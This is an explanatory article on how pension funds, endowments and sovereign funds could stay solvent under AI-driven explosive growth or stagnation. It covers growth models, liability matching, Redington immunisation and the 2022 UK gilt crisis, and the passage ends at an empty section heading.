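# How pension funds, endowments and other long-lived institutions can stay solvent if AI brings explosive growth or stagnation

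## How a long-lived fund becomes insolvent, and what AI growth could do to it

Pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and state pension systems make promises that take decades to keep. A nurse who joins a pension scheme at 25 may still draw money from it at 95, and a donor who endows a professorship usually means it to last for good. The payments an institution has promised to make in the future are its liabilities, and it is solvent if it can pay all of them in full when they fall due.

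AI makes it harder to tell whether these promises can be kept, because economists disagree widely about how it will affect growth. In some of their models, growth becomes explosive, with output rising by 30% a year or more, compared with roughly 2% in the modern United States. In others, AI changes little and a shrinking workforce brings stagnation, with decades in which output, wages and investment returns hardly rise. In still others, output soars but wages do not. Each outcome strains a different kind of promise, so it helps to know first who has promised what to whom.

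### Who makes the promise, and who pays if it fails

A defined-benefit pension fund pays a pension set by a formula, commonly a fraction of salary for each year of service, regardless of what its investments earn. The employer and workers pay in, and the fund invests the money. If the investments earn too little, the employer has to make up the shortfall, so the risk falls on the employer's owners, or on taxpayers if the employer is a government. If the employer goes bankrupt, the members bear any loss that a state insurance scheme does not cover.

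A pay-as-you-go system holds little or no fund and uses today's contributions to pay today's pensions. The average pension, as a share of the average wage, equals the contribution rate times the number of workers per pensioner. With contributions of 20% and three workers per pensioner, pensions can average 60% of the wage. With two workers per pensioner, they can average only 40%, unless the government raises the rate or finds money elsewhere. Political decisions determine how workers and pensioners share the risk. Because contributions come out of wages, a boom that didn't raise wages would do little for the system.

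An endowment, such as a university's, usually owes no fixed sum to a named person. A spending rule sets its annual payout, often at 4% or 5% of its average value over the last few years. Such an endowment can hardly go bankrupt, because its payouts fall along with its value, but it can still lose most of its purchasing power. Suppose it spends 5% at the start of every year and loses 1% a year after inflation on the rest. After 30 years it has made every payment on schedule, but it has 16% of its original purchasing power, and students and researchers have borne the loss through smaller payments.

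Sovereign wealth funds belong to governments, which often build them from oil or gas revenue. Norway's guideline lets the government spend about 3% of its fund's value a year. Citizens bear the risk through the national budget.

### Present value and the funding ratio

To judge solvency today, actuaries have to value payments due decades from now. They use present value, the sum that would grow into the payment by its due date if invested now at a given interest rate. A payment P due in T years has a present value of P / (1 + r)^T, where r is the rate.

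A promise to pay 156 in thirty years, measured in today's purchasing power, has a present value of 100 at a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 1.5%. The same promise is worth 75 at 2.5% and 36 at 5%. The usual measure of this sensitivity is duration, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of a bond or a promise changes when interest rates move by one point. A single payment thirty years away has a duration of about 30, but a rise from 1.5% to 2.5% lowers its value by only 25%, because the approximation is most accurate for small moves.

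The funding ratio divides the value of a fund's assets by the present value of what it owes. A fund that holds 75 against this promise is 75% funded at a discount rate of 1.5% and fully funded at 2.5%. Arguments about pension solvency are therefore often arguments about the discount rate. Trustees who discount at the 5% they hope to earn on shares will report a ratio nearly three times as high as trustees who use the 1.5% yield on government bonds, though both owe the same money.

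When a pension fund has fewer assets than liabilities, paying full pensions lowers its funding ratio. If a fund with assets of 80 and liabilities of 100 pays out 5, it has 75 left against 95, and its ratio falls from 80% to 79% even without market losses. The older members are paid in full with money that the younger ones were counting on. A fund with a healthy ratio can also miss a payment if it holds assets it cannot sell in time.

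Indexation is the rule by which a promised payment rises over the years. A price-linked pension keeps its purchasing power, a wage-linked one keeps pace with workers' pay, and a GDP-linked one keeps pace with the whole economy. The choice affects adequacy, which is whether a payment, even one made in full, still supports the standard of living or the work it was meant for. Solvency can improve while adequacy worsens. If fast growth pushed up interest rates, the present value of a price-linked pension would shrink and the fund's funding ratio would improve, while the pension fell far behind everybody else's income.

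### Output, wages and returns when machines can do the work

In rich economies, output per person has long grown at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has stayed roughly constant. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts. While both hold, wages and GDP per person rise together, so over the long run it matters little whether a pension follows wages or GDP per person. Trammell and Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025, published in a journal 2026) examines when AI would break both regularities.

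Their answer depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap machines for workers. When it is below one, machines and workers are complements, so if an economy adds machines without adding workers, workers become scarce and collect much of the gain. Most evidence puts the elasticity below one in today's economies. When it is above one, machines can replace workers well enough that the economy can grow just by building more machines.

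In the extreme case, machines can do anything a worker can. Output is then Y = AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B what each machine and each worker produces. More output pays for more machines, which make more output. According to a technical note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, growth equals the share of output invested times the output from each unit of machine capital, minus depreciation. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines makes fifty cents of output a year and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. An economy that invests 20% of its output, about what the United States does, would not grow, while one that invests half would grow 15% a year.

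So full automation leads to a boom only if people reinvest much of what is produced or the machines keep improving. Trammell and Korinek expect the machines to keep improving, because inventing better ones becomes more profitable once labour is no longer the bottleneck. They expect growth to speed up year after year as a result. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that output growth could rise towards the growth rate of computing power, historically 20–30% a year.

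If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the labour share falls to zero, the interest rate has to match the return on machines, and wages keep growing at their old slow rate. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are close but imperfect substitutes, the labour share still goes to zero but wages rise quickly, because plentiful machines complement human work a little.

Wages can also fall. Suppose some goods need only robots and others need people with equipment. As robots improve, investors move capital out of the equipment that makes workers productive. Wages then rise only if productivity in the human sector grows more than α/(1−α) times as fast as robot efficiency, where α is capital's share in the human sector. With a share of one third, human-sector productivity has to grow more than half as fast as robot efficiency. A fixed supply of land or minerals makes it harder for wages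 to rise. If machines are also perfect substitutes for people, and only the machines improve, wages go to zero.

### When wages rise, stall or collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024) give a sharper condition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can perform every task a human can. They break all human work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below an automation frontier, which moves up the ranking over time, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, so they are complements.

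When machines take over a task, output rises and the remaining human tasks become more valuable, which raises wages, but displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers them. Which effect is larger depends on how much capital there is. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, labor stays scarce as long as capital per worker, in the model's units, exceeds Φ/(1−Φ). This threshold is 1 when half of tasks can be automated and 9 when nine tenths can. Below it, people and machines do the same tasks, and wages equal the cost of using machines for the same work.

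The result is a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh work out the outcome when the share of tasks that only people can still do shrinks by a constant percentage, a, each year. In their solution, g is the rate at which the economy could grow through capital accumulation alone, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below one.

- If a is at most (1−σ)g, wages grow for ever at a/(1−σ) and keep pace with output.
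- If a lies between (1−σ)g and g, wages grow at (g−a)/σ, more slowly than output.
- If a exceeds g, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

With their parameter values, g is 18% and σ is one half, so the thresholds are 9% and 18%. Automating 1% of the remaining human tasks a year then gives wage growth of 2%, close to the historical rate in rich countries. Automating 7.5% a year gives 15%. Automating 12% a year gives wage growth of 12%, while output grows by 18%. Above 18%, wages stall. These results depend on the supply of harder tasks never running out. If there is a hardest task that humans can do, machines will eventually be able to do it too, and wages will collapse however much people save.

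The timing of a fall in wages matters to anyone who has promised a wage-linked pension. If full automation takes twenty years, wages in the simulation rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates a large block of work at once but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

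The paper's starting values imply that wages fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of nearly two thirds. That estimate deserves little trust because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, the historical data used to calibrate such a model fit equally well with versions in which the wage after full automation is quite different. The 18% growth rate also depends on strong assumptions. By Korinek and Suh's formula, households end up saving 56% of output, and the return on capital after depreciation is 40% a year.

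In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a less grim result for workers by another route. He assumes that AI could do all work given enough computing power (compute), and that compute keeps growing. The economy then automates all bottleneck work (work without which growth would stop, such as producing energy). People may keep some supplementary work, perhaps hospitality or live performance. Either way, a wage cannot exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, because employers would otherwise switch to AI. That ceiling stops rising while output grows with compute, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

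Yet total wages end up no lower than they were before AI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce as they used to, so the market must pay them at least what they would earn that way. He grants that this fails if production also needs other scarce inputs, because the group would have to compete for land and energy with a far richer economy. Wages could also fall steeply from a peak reached during the transition, since the guarantee only keeps them from ending below their pre-AI level. The transition is gradual if compute is scarce, but whole occupations can suddenly lose their wage premium if compute is plentiful and clever algorithms are scarce.

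Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three scenarios to 2030, without assigning them probabilities, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. In the mildest, growth reaches 2.4% a year. In the middle one, it reaches 5.4% and the labour share falls from 60% to 56%. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15.4% a year, the labour share falls to 45% and the net return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3%. Labour income in that scenario is 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, and capital income is 81% higher. A pay-as-you-go system funded by payroll contributions would therefore collect about as much as it would have without AI, in an economy a third larger.

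Those results depend on how readily savers supply more capital when returns rise, which nobody has measured well. If supply responds weakly, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends 9.2% below its no-AI path and the return on capital reaches 10.3%. If capital is available without limit at the old return, the wage ends 30.1% above that path. Wages and returns move in opposite directions across these cases, which is only partly reassuring for a fund that owes wage-linked pensions and owns shares. Its pensions are cheap when its assets do well, but its assets earn least when wages have risen most, which is when it most needs high returns.

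At similar rates of growth, one model gives a return of 8.3% and another gives 40%, which should worry anyone planning a portfolio around them. The gap comes from how the models treat saving. In Korinek and Suh's model, people who expect to be much richer soon will lend only at very high rates. The 2026 paper leaves out this effect, but says that including it could raise the return substantially.

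### Why growth might stay slow

Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held near 2% a year for 150 years. He thinks AI may well raise it, but slowly, because production is a chain of complementary tasks with "weak links", so an abundance of one task does little good while the others stay scarce. In slides he presented at Stanford (2026), he gives the example of software, which is about 2% of GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2% richer.

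If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, an infinite supply of tasks that make up a share s of GDP multiplies output by 1/(1−s). Output rises by about 2% if those tasks make up 2% of GDP, doubles if they make up half, and rises tenfold if they make up nine tenths. This is why Jones concludes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

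*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this kind to US data. A summary from the Princeton webinar series Markus' Academy reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth and that AI may bring explosive growth after a delay of 75 years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also cites the paper's results that output is 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become visible some time after 2100. If this is right, a fund with thirty-year liabilities will have paid them off long before growth explodes. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), written by a journal editor, finds a strong case that the effects will be modest in the medium term.

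But the model also has a fast scenario, in which progress everywhere resembles Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computer chips' performance, and growth reaches 13% by 2040. That figure comes from Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Its writer expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. He accepts the model's algebra but disagrees with Jones about when the last tasks will be automated.

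The standard theory of innovation includes a further condition for stagnation. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. In the version that Trammell and Korinek set out, technology's long-run growth rate equals population growth times a ratio that measures how productive research effort is. One well-known estimate of that ratio is about a third, in which case population growth of 1% a year sustains technological growth of about a third of a percent a year. If the population stays constant, technological growth fades to zero, and if the population shrinks, it fades faster. Rich countries have grown faster than the formula allows in part by moving a rising share of their people into research, and that share can't rise forever.

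On the same estimate, AI that automates only research would cause a temporary burst of growth, then raise the sustainable growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to a half. Growth would still eventually stop if the population stopped growing. But the estimate is an average across the economy, and the ratio may be about 5 for computer chips and appears to exceed 1 for software. If automated research behaves more like research in those fields, each advance would speed up the next and growth would not stagnate.

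AI might also disappoint. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) relays the theory that productivity slowed because the gains from computers and the internet ran out before AI and robots were ready. It also warns that language models had already been trained on most of the web's text and might stay expensive to run. Models have kept improving since, so the stronger worry now concerns the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's simulations include phases in which productivity growth slows while automation advances, because productivity on the tasks left to people improves so slowly.

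Successful automation could itself lead to stagnation. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, labour stops being scarce after twenty-five, and the economy eventually stops growing. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a hard limit is near, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth. They calculate that if technology keeps advancing and resources earn 5% of income, full automation would raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

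When growth is low, savers do not expect to get richer, so they accept low returns. The fund's assets then earn little, and the low interest rates raise the present value of everything it owes.

### Four paths and three promises: an invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A fund has 100 today and will make a single payment in thirty years. It can buy shares, or it can buy inflation-linked bonds (government bonds whose payments rise with prices) at a real yield of 1.5% and hold them for the full thirty years. The economy follows one of four paths, and all amounts are in today's purchasing power.

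On the stagnation path, output and wages are flat, and the fund has bought shares at prices based on an expected AI boom. The ordinary path resembles recent decades. On the two fast paths, output grows by 15% a year, half the usual threshold for explosive growth. Wages also grow on one of them, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model when automation is fast but investment keeps up. On the other, wages do not grow.

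The fund might have made any of three promises. The price-linked promise pays 156, exactly what the bonds will yield. The wage-linked promise starts at 100 and rises with real wages, which also brings it to 156 on the ordinary path. The GDP-linked promise starts at 100 and rises with output.

| | Stagnation | Ordinary | Fast and shared | Fast, flat wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 0% | 2% | 15% | 15% |
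| Wage growth a year | 0% | 1.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Return on shares a year | −1% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Bonds are worth, year 30 | 156 | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| Shares are worth, year 30 | 74 | 432 | 6,621 | 6,621 |
| Fund owes, price-linked | 156 | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| Fund owes, wage-linked | 100 | 156 | 6,621 | 100 |
| Fund owes, GDP-linked | 100 | 181 | 6,621 | 6,621 |

Dividing what the fund has by what it owes gives the share of each promise that it can keep.

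| | Stagnation | Ordinary | Fast and shared | Fast, flat wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds, price-linked promise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bonds, wage-linked promise | 156% | 100% | 2% | 156% |
| Bonds, GDP-linked promise | 156% | 86% | 2% | 2% |
| Shares, price-linked promise | 47% | 277% | 4,236% | 4,236% |
| Shares, wage-linked promise | 74% | 277% | 100% | 6,621% |
| Shares, GDP-linked promise | 74% | 239% | 100% | 100% |

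Bonds cover the price-linked promise on all four paths because the fund chose them to match it. They also cover the wage-linked promise on three paths, but only 2% of it on the fourth. Shares fail to cover either promise in stagnation.

Holding both bonds and shares helps, but no mix of the two pays the wage-linked promise in full on every path. With 32% in bonds and the rest in shares, the fund has just enough to pay the promise in stagnation and pays it easily on the ordinary path and the path with flat wages. When growth is fast and shared, it covers 69% of the promise, and paying in full would require holding only shares.

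Even the 100% entries for shares on the fast paths depend entirely on the example's assumption that the return on shares equals growth. If shares earned the 8.3% that Korinek and colleagues find in their extreme scenario, the fund would have 1,094 after thirty years, enough to cover about 17% of a wage-linked promise under fast shared growth. The example provides no evidence on the measured labour share or on whether interest rates already reflect any such future.

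The price-linked row is the safe choice for solvency, but the payout may not be adequate. Suppose a donor gives 100, the current cost of a year of a professor's work, to pay one professor's salary for one year, thirty years from now. The university buys the bonds and has 156 when the time comes. If growth has been fast and wages have kept pace, a year's salary is now 6,621, and the gift pays for about nine days. If growth has been just as fast but wages have stayed flat, the gift pays for the full year with 56 left over, in an economy sixty-six times as large.

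## The case for matching assets to promises

A pension promise is a debt with a due date. If a fund buys an asset that pays the same sum on that date, it no longer needs to predict the economy to keep the promise. This is why bonds covered the price-linked promise on all four paths of the invented example. Running a whole fund this way, with assets whose value moves with the value of the promises, is called liability-driven investing, or LDI.

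Matching assets to promises becomes more attractive the more people disagree about the future. A trustee who has matched a fixed promise can still pay it after being wrong about how AI affects growth and returns, whereas one who plans to pay it out of share returns is relying on a forecast. If the forecast fails, members, employers or taxpayers cover the loss, although few of them had any say in the decision.

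### From immunisation to swaps

Actuaries at British life insurers were the first to work out why assets should be matched to promises. Slides from the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2017) quote a 1937 remark by J.D. Binns of the insurer Scottish Widows, who saw that assets should mature somewhat later than liabilities. If interest rates then fall, the insurer earns less on the money it reinvests, but the rise in the value of its existing assets compensates. Redington (1952) expressed this idea mathematically in *Review of the Principles of Life-Office Valuations*.

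Redington, the actuary of the Prudential, compared the cash an insurer expects to pay out with the cash it expects from its investments, interest included. Suppose the two have the same present value today, so that the gap between them, S, is zero. If the interest rate changes by h, the new gap is approximately

h·S′ + ½h²·S″

where S′ and S″ are the first and second derivatives of the gap with respect to the interest rate. S′ is zero when the average date of the incoming cash equals the average date of the outgoing cash, with each payment weighted by its present value. S″ is positive when the incoming cash is more spread out around that date. An insurer that meets both conditions makes a small gain whichever way rates move, and Redington called its fund immunised.

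A promise to pay 100 in twenty years, in today's purchasing power, is worth 67.3 at a real interest rate of 2%. A fund could put half of that sum into a bond that makes a single payment after ten years and half into one that pays after thirty, so that the average maturity is twenty years. If rates jump to 5%, the promise is worth 37.7 and the bonds 39.3. If rates fall to zero, the promise is worth 100 and the bonds 102.

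This works only if all rates move together, as Redington assumed. If the thirty-year rate alone rises from 2% to 3%, the bonds fall to 58.8 while the promise stays at 67.3, and the fund is 13% short.

A fund can avoid that problem by holding, for every payment it owes, a bond that pays the same amount on the same day. Redington called this "absolute" matching and described it as "absolutely immune to all changes in interest however violent". It is hard to do with ordinary bonds because they pay interest before they mature, which brings forward the average date of their payments. By his formula, even the payments on a bond that never matures are on average only about forty years away when rates are 2.5%, and about twenty when they are 5%. A pension scheme that has just enrolled a 25-year-old may owe money seventy years from now.

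Interest-rate swaps help fill the gap. A bank agrees to pay the fund a fixed rate for decades, and the fund pays the bank the short-term rate, which varies. When long-term rates fall, the right to receive the old fixed rate becomes more valuable, as do the fund's promises. An inflation swap works the same way for pensions that rise with prices. The fund puts up little money at the start, so it can match more promises than it has the cash to cover.

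### What happens to 100 due in twenty years

Two funds each hold 67 against that promise. One owns an inflation-linked bond that will pay exactly 100 on the day the promise falls due. The other holds short-term deposits and earns whatever the real rate is. The real rate then changes once, immediately, and stays at its new level.

| Real interest rate | Value of the promise today | Funding ratio, matched fund | Funding ratio, deposits | Deposits are worth, year 20 |
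|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0% | 100 (up 49%) | 100% | 67% | 67 |
| Stays at 2% | 67 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Rises to 5% | 38 (down 44%) | 100% | 179% | 179 |

The shortfall in the top row is more than an accounting loss. If stagnation holds the real rate at zero for twenty years, the second fund ends with 67 and owes 100. Falling rates have ruined life insurers that guaranteed returns without holding assets to match. Shares would make up the fund's shortfall only if they did well in a stagnant economy.

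A matched fund gives up the gain in the bottom row. Redington warned fellow actuaries that immunisation "is against profit as well as loss" and doubted that it was always wise to adopt it in full. But if the promise is fixed in real terms, members have no claim on the extra 79, and the matched fund stays solvent.

Smaller market moves show the same pattern. When yields on gilts (British government bonds) declined in October 2026, a growth-focused model scheme tracked by the consultancy Broadstone fell from 94.0% funded to 92.5%, according to Actuarial Post's *October gilt yield fall brings funding deterioration*. The matching-focused scheme fell only from 89.2% to 88.7%.

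### Bond yields or expected returns?

American public pension plans generally discount their promises at the return they expect on their investments. A plan that expects 5% after inflation needs only 38 to cover the 100, compared with 67 if it discounted at a 2% bond yield. *Financial Regulation, Pension Investment, and Economic Growth* (Matt 2026) notes in passing that this practice can hide deficits.

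The economists Robert Novy-Marx and Joshua Rauh have criticised the practice since 2009. They argue that the value of a debt depends on how certain the creditor is to be paid, so the debtor's investments matter only if they raise the risk of default. If two states owe identical pensions but one holds bonds and the other holds shares, the state with shares reports a smaller debt under the American method. The state with bonds could reduce its reported debt overnight by swapping them for riskier assets, without changing any pension payment.

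Defenders of the practice answer that a state doesn't close down, so it can wait out a decade of poor returns. If it set contributions by assuming its investments would earn only bond yields, they argue, today's taxpayers would probably pay in more than the pensions turn out to need, and contributions would fluctuate with the bond market.

Those are fair points about how fast to pay money in, but they don't make 38 enough to secure a promise of 100. If 5% is the middle of the range of likely returns, a fund that starts with 38 has an even chance of falling short. A longer horizon does not remove this risk, because the range of possible final sums widens with time. The bond yield is the right rate for judging whether a plan can pay in full, while the expected return helps estimate how much the sponsor will probably have to contribute.

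The choice matters more if forecasts of an AI boom become respectable. A plan that assumed the 8.3% return from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would report that assets of 20 are enough to cover the promised 100.

### When AI companies set the discount rate

Company pension plans commonly discount at the yield on AA-rated corporate bonds, which falls between these two approaches. In Britain the yield on long-dated AA bonds was 6.03% in June 2026, up from 5.60% a year earlier, according to PwC (2026). That yield depends on which companies are rated AA, and AI is changing which ones are.

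The insurer and investment manager MetLife estimates that firms with significant AI-related debt make up more than a third of a widely used index of AA bonds. Three of the index's ten largest issuers are hyperscalers, the technology companies that run vast data centres. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all borrowing by investment-grade companies. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand lies behind the spending.

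If investors begin to doubt these companies, their bond yields rise and pull up the average AA yield. The pension plan's liabilities then shrink on paper, possibly in the same month that its shares in the same companies fall. If the rating agencies then downgrade the companies, their bonds leave the AA group and the average yield drops. For example, if a third of the group yields 7% and the rest 5.5%, the average is 6%. Once the higher-yielding third leaves, the average is 5.5%, and the present value of 100 due in twenty years rises from 31 to 34, about a tenth.

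This has a precedent in June 2012, when rating agencies downgraded several large banks. Two of them, BNP Paribas and JPMorgan Chase, had made up 22% of the index the month before. MetLife does not predict a repeat.

The employer's accounts would change, and so might the contributions it has to make, even though the pensions themselves would stay the same. A plan that had tried to match its liabilities with AA bonds would still hold the downgraded ones.

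### The gilt crisis of September 2022

The most serious evidence against LDI comes from Britain, where pension schemes had put over £1 trillion into such strategies, and many had borrowed to do it. More than 40% of schemes were in deficit in 2021, and the trustees of those schemes often wanted gilts to match their promises and shares to close the deficit. They could have both if an LDI fund borrowed against its gilts to buy more gilts. The fund usually borrowed through repo, in which it sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price, so that the bond serves as security for a loan.

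Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained the mechanics in a letter to Parliament. An LDI fund might hold gilts worth 100, half of them bought with borrowed money, which gives it a cushion of 50. If gilt prices fall by 30%, the gilts are worth 70, the debt is still 50 and the cushion is 20. The lenders then want more collateral (assets pledged as security). The fund has to provide it, get money from its pension schemes, or sell gilts to repay some of the debt.

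Long-dated gilts fall sharply in value when yields rise. A holding worth 100 that pays out in twenty years loses about 18 when its yield rises from 2% to 3%, and about 32 when it rises to 4%. An investor who borrowed to buy the gilts bears all of that loss, because the lender is still owed the full amount.

Thirty-year gilts yielded about 1.2% at the start of 2022. On Thursday 22 September, their yields rose about 0.2 points. The next day the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, yields rose another 0.3 points, and some LDI managers told the Bank that they were worried. On Monday yields rose about 0.5 points more. Managers then warned that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts quickly, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day.

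Yields dipped on Tuesday morning but climbed 0.67 percentage points by the evening. Several managers told the Bank that some of their funds were about to owe more than they owned and would probably start winding up the next day. Lenders would then have seized the gilts and sold them, pushing prices down further and bringing more funds to the same point.

The Bank stepped in late on the morning of Wednesday 28 September. It offered to buy long-dated gilts until 14 October, and the thirty-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) explains that Bank officials had considered lending through the banks instead, but the funds needed to reduce their debts and would not have wanted another loan. The Bank could have spent up to £65 billion under its first plan. On 10 October it doubled the daily limit to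 £10 billion, and the next day it added inflation-linked gilts. It bought £19.3 billion in total, of which £7.2 billion was inflation-linked, and had sold everything by 12 January 2023.

The purchases gave the funds time to pay down debt. LDI investors cut their repo borrowing by around £25 billion, or 12%, between 22 September and 14 October, according to *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog. Pinter's *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, which uses records of individual trades, found that the firms with the largest repo and swap positions beforehand sold more gilts. Wilkins (2024) points out that British banks came through the same rise in yields without such trouble.

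### Solvent and out of cash

Many of the schemes invested in these funds became healthier as the crisis went on. An invented scheme, for example, owes payments in twenty years that are worth 100 today. It has 55 in shares and 25 in an LDI fund, which has borrowed 50 and holds 75 of twenty-year gilts. Real yields then rise from 2% to 4%.

| | Before | After yields rise | After selling the gilts, if yields fall back |
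|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Gilts in the LDI fund | 75 | 51 | 0 |
| Borrowing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Assets after borrowing | 80 | 56 | 56 |
| Value of the promises | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Funding ratio | 80% | 82% | 56% |

The scheme's funding ratio has improved, yet its LDI fund has less than 1 left and cannot meet another call from its lenders. The 55 in shares would easily cover the call, but the lenders won't wait for the trustees to agree to a sale, sell the shares and move the cash. Pooled funds, which serve many small schemes, had the most trouble collecting money in time.

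In the last column, the fund sells its gilts when their price is lowest and repays the loan. If yields then return to 2%, the promises are worth 100 again, but the scheme no longer owns the bonds that would have risen with them. Breeden made the same point in a 2023 Bank of England speech, *The building blocks of resilience*, saying that schemes lose out if funds unwind their hedges just when schemes most need them.

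Borrowing turned a tolerable loss into an emergency. A scheme that owned its gilts outright would have received no collateral calls. This answers much of the objection to matching, but not all of it, because schemes in deficit can't afford to match every promise without borrowing.

### Buffers for a fast rise in rates

Regulators responded by setting a minimum for the yield buffer, the rise in yields that would wipe out an LDI fund's cushion. The Bank of England's *LDI minimum resilience* (2023) recommends at least 2.5 percentage points. Of this, 1.7 points cover a five-day market-wide shock of a size expected once a century, and 0.8 points cover the risks of the fund's own assets. This minimum is for schemes that can deliver collateral within five days, and slower schemes need a larger buffer. The Pensions Regulator (2024) reported issuing guidance on borrowing in LDI within a month of the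 recommendation.

Ireland, where many of the funds are based, made a buffer of 3 points compulsory in July 2024. The Central Bank of Ireland estimates that the median fund had only about 2.25 points in June 2022, and that funds with less than 3 points did most of the selling in the crisis. The median has since stayed between 3.5 and 4.5 points. The new rules were tested in early 2026, when conflict in the Middle East pushed gilt yields up. The share of the group's gilts held by funds with buffers between 3 and 3.5 points rose from almost zero in February to 20% in April, but no fund had used its limited permission to go below 3. The Central Bank also calculated that an instant 3-point rise in yields would leave the funds short of cash equal to 1.8% of their net assets, about a sixth of the shortfall in early 2022.

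Those buffers are sized for a shock like the one in 2022. Economists dispute whether AI will raise interest rates, but if it does, the rise could be larger than it was then. The table starts from a real yield of 2% and shows the loss on 100 invested in twenty-year bonds and the most a fund could have borrowed to buy them without being wiped out.

| Rise in yields | Loss on 100 of bonds | Most the fund can have borrowed |
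|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18 | 82 |
| 2 points | 32 | 68 |
| 3 points | 44 | 56 |
| 5 points | 62 | 38 |
| 10 points | 85 | 15 |

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the return on capital rises by 1.8 percentage points by 2030. If bond yields rose as much over several years, any fund that follows the current rules could top up its collateral gradually. But bond prices depend on what investors expect, so several years' rise in yields could happen in a week if investors suddenly came to expect explosive growth. The Bank's 2.5 points come from past moves in gilt yields, over a period when no such shift in expectations occurred.

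A fund that takes the possibility seriously should probably test itself against a sudden 5-point rise in yields, which means borrowing no more than 38 for every 100 of long bonds. It should also decide in advance which other assets it will hand over, and practise handing them over within five days. The choice of assets matters because a Bank exercise simulating a severe market shock found that schemes rushing to top up their LDI funds may sell corporate bonds, and that the market for these can seize up abruptly, according to Pensions Age's *UK pension funds more resilient following LDI fund improvements*. If AI companies are among the biggest issuers of such bonds by then, a shock that began with AI could lead schemes to sell AI companies' debt.

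Public help may be quicker next time. The Bank of England has begun work on a facility to lend directly to pension funds, according to Pensions Expert's *What the next gilts market shock could look like*. The Bank is also considering minimum collateral rules for repo and wider use of central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between borrower and lender. Its preferred package is expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026).

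Many British schemes no longer need to borrow, because higher yields have cut the value of what they owe. Thirty-year gilt yields rose from around 5% in March 2026 to around 5.9% in early October (Professional Pensions, *The Big Question*, 2026). A PwC index put the schemes' average funding ratio at 123% in November, with a combined surplus of £205 billion (Professional Pensions, *DB funding levels remain 'well above' low dependency and buyout targets*, 2026). A scheme with £123 for every £100 it owes can buy the matching bonds without borrowing. The liabilities that schemes hedge through LDI had already fallen from about £1.5 trillion in 2021 to £860 billion in 2024.

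### Promises that follow wages

Matching works only if someone sells an asset that pays what the fund owes. Governments sell bonds linked to prices, but almost nobody sells bonds linked to wages. If wages grow one percentage point a year faster than a fund assumed, a wage-linked promise due in twenty years costs 22% more. In the invented example, bonds covered only 2% of the wage-linked promise when growth was fast and shared.

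For most British company schemes the problem has shrunk. Pension Protection Fund figures cited by the Central Bank of Ireland show that only 4% of schemes still admit new members and only a quarter let existing members build up further benefits. Once a worker stops earning new benefits, the pension usually depends on past salary and later price rises, so inflation-linked bonds match it well.

An open scheme's contributions are a percentage of pay, so they rise with wages. The scheme can therefore match the pensions already earned and rely on future contributions for the rest. It can also hold some shares in case wages and profits boom together, though neither the contributions nor the shares truly match its promises. State pensions that follow wages and endowments that pay salaries are still exposed if fast growth raises wages.

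### What matching does to companies

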